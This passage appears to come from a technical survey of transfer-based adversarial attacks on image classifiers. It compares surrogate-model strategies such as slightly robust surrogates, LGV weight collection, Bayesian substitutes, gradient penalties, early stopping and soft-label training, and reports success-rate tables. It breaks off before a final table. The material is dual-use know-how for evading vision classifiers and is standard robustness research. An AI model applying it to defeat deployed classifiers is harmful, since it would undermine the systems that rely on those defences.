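*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports the same asymmetry for a single pair of networks. Every attack tested succeeded much less often from Inception-v3 to ViT-B than from ViT-B to Inception-v3. This may be partly because transformers are harder to fool. Zhang, Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which transformers also resisted direct attacks better than convolutional networks did.

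*Season* (2026) reports that on ImageNet, the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy in the input gradient was 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B. High frequencies are pixel-scale detail, so a perturbation that follows ResNet-50's gradient contains a lot of fine noise, to which a transformer may respond weakly. This explains why the two families differ, but it explains the asymmetry in transfer between them only if the coarser patterns made on a transformer also work on convolutional networks.

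Most of the methods in this section can't help much with the harder task of attacking a transformer from a convolutional surrogate, because they modify the attention module and so need a transformer as the surrogate. Zhang, Huang and colleagues adapted Token Gradient Regularization to a convolutional surrogate, a 152-layer ResNet. It succeeded against Inception-ResNet-v2 67.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for MI-FGSM, but they tested this version only on convolutional targets. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design would do better to use a transformer as the surrogate, or to attack an ensemble of both kinds. With a convolutional surrogate, changing the backward pass usually isn't enough to fool a transformer. In Wang, Mo and colleagues' main comparison, RFA, which uses a slightly robust surrogate, was the only ResNet-50 attack that fooled ConViT-B more than 19% of the time.

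## Adversarially trained surrogates

RFA, the only ResNet-50 attack that did well against ConViT-B, gets its advantage from mild adversarial training of the surrogate's weights. It does not change the forward or backward pass. Stronger adversarial training can make a surrogate much worse, and much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from differences in how robust their surrogates were.

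### How the training changes input gradients

Adversarial training, introduced in the first section, minimises the loss on the worst perturbation of each image within a budget. For a network with parameters θ, the objective is:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The training budget ρ limits the perturbation δ during training and is separate from the attacker's budget ε. For each batch of images, a few steps of PGD on the current network approximate the inner maximum. A weight update then lowers the loss on the resulting images. With ρ = 0, this is ordinary training.

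Suppose the budget limits the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If ρ is small, the inner maximum is approximately

$$J(x) + \rho \, \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_2$$

so the training penalises long input gradients. Shorter gradients alone wouldn't help a transfer attack, since most base attacks use only the signs. The training must also change the gradient's direction.

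As an example, suppose a linear classifier chooses between two classes by adding up three weighted features. On average, a unit of weight on each feature adds 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, respectively, to the margin in favour of the correct class. An adversary who can shift every feature by ρ reduces each of these amounts by ρ.

| Feature | Ordinary training | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
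| Moderate | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| Faint | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

The training gives no weight to a feature with a negative value. A linear classifier's input gradient is made of its weights, so the feature also disappears from the gradient. The small budget removes only the faint feature, while the large one removes the moderate feature too. If each network picks up its own faint features but most networks use the moderate ones, attacks made on a surrogate trained with the small budget will transfer best to an ordinary target. An $\ell_2$ budget tends to shrink the weights of faint features gradually instead of setting them to zero at a threshold.

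### Transfer as a function of the training budget

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, measured the effect on real networks. They used ten ResNet-50s from a published collection, trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. These budgets are tiny. With pixel values scaled to 0–1, a perturbation of length 0.1 spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image changes each value by 0.07 on the usual 0–255 scale, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

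They made targeted adversarial images from 1,000 validation images, one from each class, and gave each image a different target class. The base attack combined momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, and ran for 300 steps with ε = 16/255. The target models all had ordinary training and included eight convolutional networks, several vision transformers and CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions and can classify an image by comparing it with the class names.

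The table gives targeted success rates in per cent for two of the three losses tested. The logit loss directly raises the score of the chosen class.

| Loss | Training budget | Eight convolutional targets (average) | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 | 12.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 53.5 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 61.2 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| Logit | 0 | 43.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
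| Logit | 0.1 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Logit | 1 | 57.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

With the logit loss, a training budget of 0.1 raised success on convolutional targets by an average of 29 points. Attacks on ViT, which had almost always failed, succeeded about a third of the time. Among the convolutional targets, the smallest gain was on DenseNet-121, from 77.9% to 84.0%, and the largest was on a second version of ResNet-50, from 15.3% to 64.5%.

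Springer and colleagues report that success on convolutional targets peaked at a training budget of about 0.1 and then fell substantially, while attacks on transformers worked best at a somewhat larger budget. They suggest a compromise for an attacker who doesn't know the target's design. But the peak at 0.1 was for the logit loss. With cross-entropy, the surrogate trained with a budget of 1 beat the one trained with 0.1 on six of the eight convolutional targets. The best budget therefore depends on the attack as well as the target, and an attacker would need another network to tune it on.

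Untargeted attacks also transferred better from slightly robust surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the pattern was similar but weaker.

### Why a small budget helps and a large one hurts

Springer and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in transfer success to the features that networks share. On this account, an adversarial image made on an ordinary network relies on a few fragile features, which other networks may lack. A slightly robust network uses features that overlap with those of every target. As the training budget grows, the network begins to lose features that ordinary networks still use, so the attack no longer alters them. Other work attributes the same curve to the smoothness of the surrogate's loss and the similarity of its gradients to the target's.

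They tested the idea by attacking a network's internal representation, the values in its second-to-last layer. They picked ten images to imitate and, for each one, altered the same 990 other images to bring the surrogate's representations of them as close as possible to its representation of the chosen image. They then measured the cosine similarity between the target's representations of each altered image and the image it imitated. High similarity means the perturbation changed the target's features in the same way as the surrogate's.

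The table averages the results over the eight convolutional networks and over three transformers trained on ImageNet labels. The second column converts the $\ell_2$ budget into an equal change to every pixel value.

| Training budget | Even change per value (0–255 scale) | Similarity, convolutional | Similarity, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.055 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.443 | 0.082 |
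| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.496 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.539 | 0.187 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.523 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.496 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.410 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.369 | 0.083 |

The similarity and the targeted success rate with the logit loss peak at about the same budgets. At a budget of 3, a robust surrogate is barely better than an ordinary one for convolutional targets, but still more than twice as good for transformers.

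This is good evidence that slightly robust networks share more features with ordinary ones, but the levels of similarity are hard to interpret. Representations of unrelated images can also be similar, and the table of results has no figure for unaltered images. For CLIP, the similarity was already 0.529 with the ordinary surrogate, whose targeted attacks on CLIP failed more than 99% of the time, and it peaked at only 0.613. Most of that similarity may have nothing to do with the attack, although Springer and colleagues call the transfer of features to CLIP high.

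On CIFAR-10, the similarity peaked earlier, at a budget of 0.03 or 0.05 for nearly every target. This is probably because CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, about a fiftieth as many as the ImageNet images, so the same $\ell_2$ length means a larger change to each value. Budgets of 0.03 to 0.05 come to about 0.14 to 0.23 per value, within the range that worked best on ImageNet.

### RFA in a later comparison

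The extended skip gradient paper, by Wang, Mo and colleagues, also tests slightly robust surrogates, this time with untargeted attacks. It calls the method RFA, which its reference list attributes to Springer and colleagues. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for RFA and for PGD on an ordinary surrogate of the same architecture, against the same seven convolutional targets and three transformers as before.

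| Surrogate | Conv. targets, PGD | Conv. targets, RFA | Transformers, PGD | Transformers, RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.9 | 81.8 | 8.3 | 53.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 21.9 | 33.9 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| ViT-B | 10.0 | 29.2 | 16.8 | 49.8 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, RFA fooled ConViT-B 36.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% for PGD. Part of that gap could come from the base attack, because Springer and colleagues' attack includes momentum and random resizing, which plain PGD lacks. But the base attack can't explain all of it, since SIA, a much stronger attack than PGD, reached only 6.6% from an ordinary ResNet-50.

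RFA's advantage over SIA depends on how different the target is from the surrogate. RFA reached 87.7% against VGG-16, slightly below SIA's 90.9%, but it led by 24 points against Inception-v4 and by 30 against ConViT-B. An attacker who knows that the target is an older convolutional network therefore gains little by using a robust surrogate instead of a good input transformation.

A single slightly robust surrogate also did better than an ensemble of ordinary ones. PGD on an ensemble of ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and Inception-v3 fooled ConViT-B 11.4% of the time and Inception-v4 51.1% of the time. RFA with ResNet-50 alone reached 36.8% and 66.5%, and with all three architectures it reached 39.6% and 77.0%.

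The gain was much smaller with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. A training budget that suits ResNet-50 may not suit every architecture. Springer and colleagues could not check this because they lacked the computing time to train other surrogates and tested only ResNet-50.

### Two recent studies that seem to disagree

Two papers from late 2025 seem to contradict each other. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, conclude that adversarially trained networks are better surrogates than ordinary ones. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, conclude that how robust a defended surrogate is matters little, and that defended surrogates do much worse than undefended ones against undefended targets.

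Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with a max-norm budget of 2/255. They tested transfer from four small surrogates (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) to eight larger targets, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each model. The attack had a budget of 16/255 and combined momentum with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over copies of the image ranging from black to normal brightness.

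Fenaux and colleagues used published defended networks from RobustBench as surrogates instead of training their own. RobustBench is a benchmark that ranks defences by their accuracy under a strong direct attack called AutoAttack. Most of these defences use adversarial training, but the collection includes other kinds. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and on ImageNet with ε = 4/255, the same budgets that RobustBench uses. For each dataset, they chose the worst, median and best defended networks as surrogates.

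The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost to the attack, after subtracting the errors they make on unaltered images. For Fenaux and colleagues, the table uses the median defended surrogate and the mean of the nine attacks.

| Surrogate → target | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, ε = 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
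|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 45.4 | 71.4 | 33.2 |
| Robust → ordinary | 51.7 | 20.9 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary → robust | 16.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Robust → robust | 51.2 | 9.0 | 4.2 |

The main disagreement is in the second row. Against ordinary targets, robust surrogates did six points better than ordinary ones in Awad and colleagues' experiments, but 25 to 50 points worse in Fenaux and colleagues' experiments.

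The amount of robustness probably explains most of this. A change of 2/255 to every value of an ImageNet image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 3. The two kinds of budget aren't interchangeable, but this puts Awad and colleagues' networks near 3 on Springer and colleagues' scale, well past the peak. At that point, Springer and colleagues found almost no advantage for convolutional targets and a clear one for transformers. Awad and colleagues' results fit this pattern well. In their attacks from convolutional surrogates, adversarially training the surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary convolutional targets by a further five points and that of an ordinary ViT-B by a further 18.

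Changing every ImageNet value by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 6, which is larger than any budget Springer and colleagues tried. Networks trained to withstand perturbations that large ignore many of the features an ordinary target uses. The attack budget also puts Fenaux and colleagues' surrogates at a disadvantage. When ε is no larger than the perturbations a network was trained to resist, the attack often can't fool even the surrogate. Awad and colleagues, by contrast, used an attack budget eight times their training budget. Neither study varied the two budgets separately, so we don't know how much each contributes.

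LGV, one of Fenaux and colleagues' nine attacks, offers some support for this explanation. It continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before computing the adversarial images. With the median defended CIFAR-10 network as the surrogate, LGV raised the error rate of ordinary targets to 91.9%, while none of the other eight attacks reached 30%. Fenaux and colleagues believe that the extra training reduces the surrogate's robustness. If so, a strongly defended network can become a good surrogate once it has lost enough of that robustness.

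Even in Awad and colleagues' results, ordinary surrogates produced stronger attacks than robust ones in three cases where the target was an ordinary network closely related to the surrogate. DenseNet-201 kept 8.5% accuracy on adversarial images from an ordinary DenseNet-121 and 12.0% on images from the robust one. EfficientNet-B7 kept 14.4% on images from the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 and 22.9% on images from the robust one, and ViT-B kept 33.9% and 39.5% on images from the ordinary and robust ViT-Tiny. Similar networks probably share some of the fragile features that adversarial training removes. The MobileNets were an exception, as MobileNetV3-Large kept 21.3% accuracy on images from the ordinary MobileNetV2 and only 11.1% on images from the robust one.

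Awad and colleagues' comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. They took their ordinary networks pre-trained from a public library but trained the robust versions themselves. For the convolutional networks, they used the loss on clean validation images to decide when to stop training, and early stopping may itself improve a surrogate. Springer and colleagues' networks make a better comparison because they differ mainly in their budgets.

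### What the robustness ranking measured

The claim that a surrogate's robustness doesn't matter rests on a separate experiment. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, divided the ranking into ten equal groups and picked one network at random from each. They used each of the ten as a surrogate against all the other defended CIFAR-10 networks. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogates' robustness and their transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5.

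Every surrogate in the ranking was a published defence and every target was defended, so the experiment didn't test slightly robust surrogates or undefended targets. Its result therefore doesn't contradict Springer and colleagues.

The result is also weak evidence of no relationship. With only ten surrogates, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Correlation measures only a linear trend, so if transfer rose with robustness and then fell, as it did for Springer and colleagues, the correlation could be close to zero even if robustness had a large effect. The ten networks also came from different research groups and differ in architecture and training data as well as robustness.

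Fenaux and colleagues' larger tables show a slight advantage for more robust surrogates. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, the worst defended surrogate added 7.2 points of error on average, the median one 9.0 and the best one 8.3. On ImageNet, the figures were 3.4, 4.2 and 4.4. These differences are small compared with the gap between any of these surrogates and an undefended one.

### Matching the surrogate to a defended target

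All the evidence shows that an ordinary surrogate is a poor choice against an adversarially trained target. Springer and colleagues tested targets trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. Targeted adversarial images from the ordinary ResNet-50 didn't transfer to them, but success rose substantially as the surrogate's training budget increased. Against ordinary targets, increasing that budget eventually reduced success.

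The linear example above suggests why. A target trained with a large budget ignores faint and moderate features. An ordinary surrogate's gradients include both, which directs much of the perturbation at features the target doesn't use. A surrogate trained with a similar budget concentrates the perturbation on the strong features that the target still uses.

A slightly robust surrogate barely improves transfer to adversarially trained targets. Wang, Mo and colleagues ran RFA against the three such targets on which they had tested the skip gradient method. RFA's success rates were 21.7%, 9.4% and 4.4%, compared with 21.3%, 8.8% and 4.0% for PGD on an ordinary surrogate. Each gain is less than a point, whereas RFA beat PGD by 34 points on ConViT-B.

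Awad and colleagues found by far the largest benefit from matching. Their robust targets kept 48.1% accuracy on images from ordinary surrogates but only 13.2% on images from robust ones. They warn that widespread adversarial training could make networks more vulnerable to attacks crafted on one another. Their targets were only lightly defended, though. Under a direct 20-step PGD attack, their robust DenseNet-121 was 33.3% accurate at ε = 2/255 and 8.1% accurate at 5/255. The transfer attack used ε = 16/255, far more than these networks could resist, so the result shows mainly that a light defence fails when the attacker's surrogate has the same one.

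To explain the shared weakness, Awad and colleagues mapped the pixels that influenced the predictions of robust and ordinary versions of DenseNet-121. In an ostrich image, the robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. This agrees with the idea that robust networks share broader features, but the evidence is a few illustrative images.

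Strong defences held up much better in Fenaux and colleagues' tests, although matching still helped. VNI-FGSM, a close relative of VMI-FGSM that adds a look-ahead step to the momentum, had its best average gain with the median defended surrogate. The error rate of defended CIFAR-10 targets rose by 3.4 points on images from undefended surrogates and by 17.2 points on images from that surrogate. On ImageNet, the increases were 1.7 and 8.1 points. Tests that use only undefended surrogates therefore understate the threat to defended networks about fivefold for this attack. However, roughly 70% of the CIFAR-10 classifications were still correct.

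An attacker often won't know whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice as a game in which the attacker picks a defended or undefended surrogate and the defender picks a defended or undefended target. These are the error rates, in per cent, for VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10:

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.6 | 15.7 |
| Defended | 29.8 | 29.5 |

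If $p$ is the probability that the target is undefended, the undefended surrogate is the better choice when

$$85.6p + 15.7(1-p) > 29.8p + 29.5(1-p)$$

which holds when $p$ is above about 0.2. On ImageNet, the threshold is almost the same, at 0.22. The attacker should therefore use a strongly defended surrogate only if they are at least 80% sure that the target is defended. Telling the attacker outright helps them a little. In Fenaux and colleagues' calculations, publishing whether the model was defended cost the defender between nothing and about one percentage point of accuracy, depending on the attack and dataset.

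The game does not include a slightly robust surrogate. Based on Springer and colleagues' results and the RFA figures, such a surrogate would probably transfer better than the undefended one to undefended targets and at least as well to defended ones. That would make it the better default unless the attacker has good reason to expect a strong defence.

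## Surrogates with smoothed or averaged weights

Adversarial training improves a surrogate by changing its weights, but it multiplies the computation needed for training. Other methods change the weights with less computation. Some continue training a finished network for about ten epochs, and one stops training early. Most of these methods are meant to make the loss change more slowly as either the image or the weights change.

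### Smoothness in the input and flatness in the weights

The loss $J(x, w)$ depends on the image $x$ and the weights $w$. A network is smooth in the input if its input gradient changes slowly as the image changes. Smoothness helps an attacker directly because the gradient at one point remains useful over a longer step. A network is flat in the weights if its training loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Machine learning researchers first valued flatness because flat networks often classify new images better.

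The two properties are related. If the first layer computes $Wx$, shifting the image by δ has the same effect as a small change to the weights:

$$\Big(W + \frac{W\delta x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\Big)x = W(x + \delta)$$

A network that tolerates every small change to its first layer must also tolerate small changes to the image. In practice, flatness is only loosely linked to this robustness, because researchers usually measure flatness by averaging over many images, whereas an attacker chooses the worst perturbation δ for each image.

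Of the methods below, LGV and the Bayesian substitute model aim for flat weights, and Lipschitz regularisation aims for smoothness in the input. Early stopping and soft labels target neither property directly, though early stopping does make the input gradient smoother.

### Adding noise to the weights

In *LGV*, Gubri and colleagues first ran I-FGSM on a ResNet-50, adding fresh Gaussian noise to all 25.6 million weights at each step. With ε = 4/255, this raised the average success rate over eight targets from 23.1% to 31.4%. Adding random noise to the input gradient instead didn't help at any strength tested.

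Both kinds of noise change the input gradient, but weight noise changes it only in certain directions. To first order, weight noise $e$ changes the input gradient by $Me$, where $M$ is the derivative of that gradient with respect to the weights. The gradient therefore varies most in the directions where the gradients of networks with slightly different weights would differ most. Another network of a similar design may well differ from the surrogate in those same directions.

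A second expansion connects weight noise to the random removal of parameters. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the attack loss and the noise has standard deviation σ, averaging over the noise amounts to lowering

$$\mathcal{L} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i^2}$$

Random removal gave nearly the same penalty, except that it multiplied each second derivative by the square of the corresponding parameter. Both penalties favour images that still fool the surrogate when its weights change.

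Adding noise to the weights also requires extra computation, because it disrupts batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values using statistics from training. Gubri and colleagues recomputed these statistics on 10% of the training images for every noisy copy, so 50 copies took the equivalent of five forward passes through the whole training set.

### Collecting weights at a high learning rate

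LGV, short for large geometric vicinity, replaces the random noise with differences that arise in training:

1. Start from a trained network. Gubri and colleagues used ResNet-50s that had trained for 130 epochs.
2. Train it for ten more epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the rate at which its training began, and save the weights four times per epoch.
3. Run I-FGSM, computing each step's gradient on a different one of the 40 saved networks, in random order.

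The extra training is about 8% as long as the original run. The attack needs no more gradients than usual, but the attacker has to store 40 copies of the weights, which take about 4 GB for ResNet-50. The high learning rate lets the weights leave the narrow region where they had settled, which lowers accuracy. The 40 networks together classify 70.8% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

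The table gives success rates in per cent after 50 steps with ε = 4/255. The ResNet-50 target is a separately trained copy.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Average of eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 45.3 | 16.6 | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| Weight noise | 60.6 | 22.7 | 6.6 | 31.4 |
| Ghost networks | 63.9 | 24.1 | 6.8 | 33.6 |
| Skip gradient method | 64.4 | 33.6 | 10.7 | 39.0 |
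| Skip gradient method, momentum and random resizing | 80.9 | 56.0 | 23.6 | 57.4 |
| Average of the 40 LGV weight sets | 84.9 | 42.4 | 12.2 | 50.3 |
| LGV | 95.4 | 67.8 | 25.3 | 70.9 |
| LGV, momentum and random resizing | 96.9 | 82.2 | 45.4 | 81.6 |

LGV alone did better than every combination of the other methods. Ghost networks, which vary one model with less computation, did only slightly better than weight noise. Combining them with LGV lowered its average to about 69%, and combining LGV with the skip gradient method lowered it to about 66%. Gubri and colleagues conclude that both methods are poor substitutes for varying the weights, and that skip connections matter less for transfer than Wu and colleagues had claimed. But the skip gradient method still improved LGV against VGG-19 and two Inception networks, the targets least like the surrogate. The experiments also used a decay factor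 of 0.2, which suits an ordinary ResNet-50, and a milder decay might have suited LGV's weights better.

### Why the collected weights transfer

Gubri and colleagues propose that a target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 10 at the adversarial image and falls to $10 - 30s^2$ at distance $s$ from it. If the target has the same surface shifted by 0.5, its loss at that image is only 2.5. If the surrogate's peak were wider, with loss $10 - 4s^2$, the target's loss would be 9.

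The LGV paper measured flatness in the weights by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. It was 558 for the original network, 168 for the individual LGV networks and 30 for the network with their averaged weights. The paper also plotted the loss around adversarial images, averaged over 500 examples. The peak was sharp for the original network and broad for the LGV networks. A separate ResNet-50 had contours much like LGV's, but displaced, as the explanation predicts.

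Flatness can't be the whole explanation. The averaged network is by far the flattest, yet it transferred 20 points worse than the full set. Adding random noise to its weights raised its average only to 55.8%, so the particular differences between the 40 networks also matter. Some of their benefit carries over to other runs. Gubri and colleagues took the deviations from one LGV run and added them to the averaged network from another, which had started from a separately trained ResNet-50. This worked better than adding random noise by 8.6 points on average, but fell 7.5 points short of a complete LGV run.

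### The Bayesian substitute model

LGV reuses a fixed set of 40 networks. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) instead draws new weights at every step from a probability distribution around a trained network. The rationale is that if all networks trained for a task come from a common distribution, an image that fools many networks drawn from it should also fool the target.

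The simplest version uses a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, which is the weight noise described above and needs no training. Li, Guo and colleagues then add ten epochs of fine-tuning, in which the network learns to keep its loss low at the worst nearby weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\Delta} \; J(w + \Delta), \qquad \Delta^\star = \lambda \frac{\nabla_w J}{\lVert \nabla_w J \rVert_2}$$

Here $J$ is the average loss on the training images, and $\Delta^\star$ is the approximate solution to the inner problem, a step of length λ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. This is adversarial training that perturbs the weights instead of the pixels, so it directly seeks weights around which the loss is flat. Each update needs one gradient at the current weights and another at the shifted weights, so the 10 epochs take about as much computation as 20 ordinary ones.

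A final refinement, SWAG, builds the Gaussian from the mean and spread of the weights during fine-tuning. As with LGV, the surrogates come from a distribution shaped by training, but the attacker can draw an unlimited number of them.

The table gives success rates (%) to show what each stage adds to I-FGSM. The CIFAR-10 column averages over six targets, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ε = 4/255. The ImageNet columns use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 8/255.

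| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 43.1 | 39.2 | 29.2 | 15.6 |
| Random weights around it | 57.4 | 66.7 | 55.6 | 31.0 |
| Random weights after fine-tuning | 79.0 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 51.0 |
| Random weights after fine-tuning, with SWAG | 83.4 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 73.2 |

Fine-tuning generally improves transfer at least as much as the sampling does, and SWAG makes a large difference only on the hardest target. Over ten ImageNet targets, the full method averaged 91.3% and LGV 72.3%, but on CIFAR-10 the gap was only about four points. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage to the unlimited supply of networks, and they show that transfer improves as the number of sampled networks grows. Their fine-tuning also differs from LGV's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each change.

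The Bayesian surrogate already transfers so well that modifying the backward pass improves it little. LinBP alone averaged 52.7% on the same ten targets, and adding it to the Bayesian surrogate raised the average from 91.3% to only 92.1%.

Transfer remained difficult outside ordinary convolutional networks. The success rate rose from 4.7% to 21.7% against ViT-B, but only from 9.3% to 11.0% against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so much of that 11.0% is probably unrelated to the attack. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) extends the approach by also varying the input image.

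### Penalising the input gradient

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *LRS*, fine-tune a surrogate for ten epochs so that this constant becomes small around each training image. This targets smoothness in the input, and they stress that it differs from flatness in the weights. They use two penalties, one on the input gradient and one on its rate of change:

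$$J(x) + \lambda_1 \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_2^2, \qquad J(x) + \lambda_2 \lVert \nabla_x^2 J \rVert_2^2$$

The second penalty contains a matrix with a row and a column for every pixel value, which is far too large to compute. Wu, Luo and Wunsch therefore estimate both penalties from a second point near the image. With $d = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))$ and small step sizes $h_1$ and $h_2$, the estimates are

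$$\left(\frac{J(x + h_1 d) - J(x)}{h_1}\right)^2, \qquad \left\lVert\frac{\nabla_x J(x + h_2 d) - \nabla_x J(x)}{h_2}\right\rVert_2^2$$

The point $x + h_1 d$ is an FGSM image with a budget of $h_1$, so the method is close to adversarial training. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the attacked image, whereas this penalty lowers the difference between that loss and the loss on the clean image. The two agree for small budgets, where adversarial training also penalises the length of the input gradient.

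For ImageNet, Wu, Luo and Wunsch set $h_1$ to 0.01 and both λ values to 5, so an FGSM step that raised the loss by just 0.01 would add a severe penalty of 5 to the training objective. They set $h_2$ to 1.5. Taken literally, a step of this size would move every pixel by more than its 0–1 range, too far to measure local curvature, so their code probably shortens $d$ first.

The table gives average transfer success rates (%) of PGD attacks. The CIFAR-10 results use a DenseNet surrogate and five targets, and the ImageNet results use a ResNet-50 surrogate and ten targets.

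| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8 | 64.9 | 27.7 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 58.9 | 91.6 | 64.5 |
| Penalty on its rate of change | 64.2 | 93.7 | 67.6 |
| Both | 68.9 | 95.5 | 69.9 |

Wu, Luo and Wunsch report that these surrogates beat every competing attack on ImageNet, with a success rate of 69.9%. But their results for the other attacks are identical to those of Li, Guo and colleagues, and they leave out the two best methods from that comparison, LGV (72.3%) and the Bayesian surrogate (91.3%). The penalties do combine well with other attacks. On CIFAR-10, they raised the success rate of Admix, which mixes other images into the input, from 49.4% to 80.1%.

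The fine-tuning made the surrogates smoother. With both penalties, the estimated Lipschitz constant fell from 977 to 50 for ResNet-50 and from 5.5 to 0.6 for the DenseNet. The surrogates also became more robust. PGD images raised the regularised DenseNet's loss less than the original's, but they raised the loss of a ResNet-18 target more. Because smoothness and robustness changed together, these experiments can't show which of them improved transfer.

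### Stopping training early

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi) trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs and saved the weights after each epoch. The learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 30 and 60. All the networks reached their lowest validation loss between epochs 80 and 89, where a developer would normally take the final weights. Attacks from one ResNet-18 to another, separately trained ResNet-18 transferred best when the surrogate's weights came from between about epochs 20 and 40.

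The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of MI-FGSM against GoogLeNet with ε = 0.05 (about 13 on the 0–255 scale). The rates include images that GoogLeNet misclassifies even without the attack.

| Surrogate | Dataset | Fully trained | Best earlier epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 73.4 | 94.4 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 75.9 | 81.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 69.3 | 81.8 |
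| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 65.7 | 66.4 |

Early stopping saves training time if the attacker knows when to stop. Miller and Vosoughi found the best epoch by testing on the targets. For nearly all their attacks, the same epoch was best for every target, so an attacker could choose it by testing on another network. Early stopping didn't help when the surrogate had enough adversarial training to resist iterative attacks.

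Gradient similarity, the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's input gradients on the same clean image, can explain why transfer rises during training but not why it later falls. Similarity rose sharply after epoch 30, when transfer also improved, and it correlated with attack success for every pair of networks. In many pairs, however, it stayed high to the end of training while transfer got worse.

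The roughness of the loss surface is a more likely cause of the fall in transfer. Miller and Vosoughi estimated how quickly the input gradient changed near test images. For every architecture except MobileNetV2, this curvature reached a low point at the best epoch for transfer and was higher at the end of training. MobileNetV2 also gained least from early stopping. Late training may leave the surrogate's gradient about as similar to the target's at the clean image as before, but make it less reliable further away, where an iterative attack takes most of its steps. Momentum, which helps an attack cross rough regions, also gave a larger advantage over plain I-FGSM when curvature was higher.

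A surrogate's accuracy seems to be a poor predictor of how well its adversarial examples transfer. LGV's averaged network was less accurate than the network it came from (72.2% against 76.1%), but its adversarial examples transferred more than twice as well.

### Training on another network's predictions

An ordinary training label assigns an image to one class and gives every other class a probability of zero. A soft label gives the probabilities another network predicts for every class, so a photograph of a papillon might have some probability of being a chihuahua. Researchers call this extra information dark knowledge. In *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022) train a surrogate, the dark surrogate model, entirely on soft labels from a teacher network. They argue that this teaches the surrogate the features of all the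 classes an image resembles.

On CIFAR-10, soft labels alone made almost no difference, because the teacher was so confident about its training images that its predictions were nearly the same as ordinary labels. Yang, Xiao and Yu therefore used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and labeled the mixed images with the teacher. With a DenseNet-121 surrogate and a ResNet-18 target, FGSM succeeded 45.2% of the time after ordinary training, 46.2% with soft labels, and 72.2% with soft labels and CutMix.

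They then trained ResNet-18 surrogates on ImageNet and attacked nine targets, six of them defended, with ε = 16 and a strong base attack. Average success rates were:

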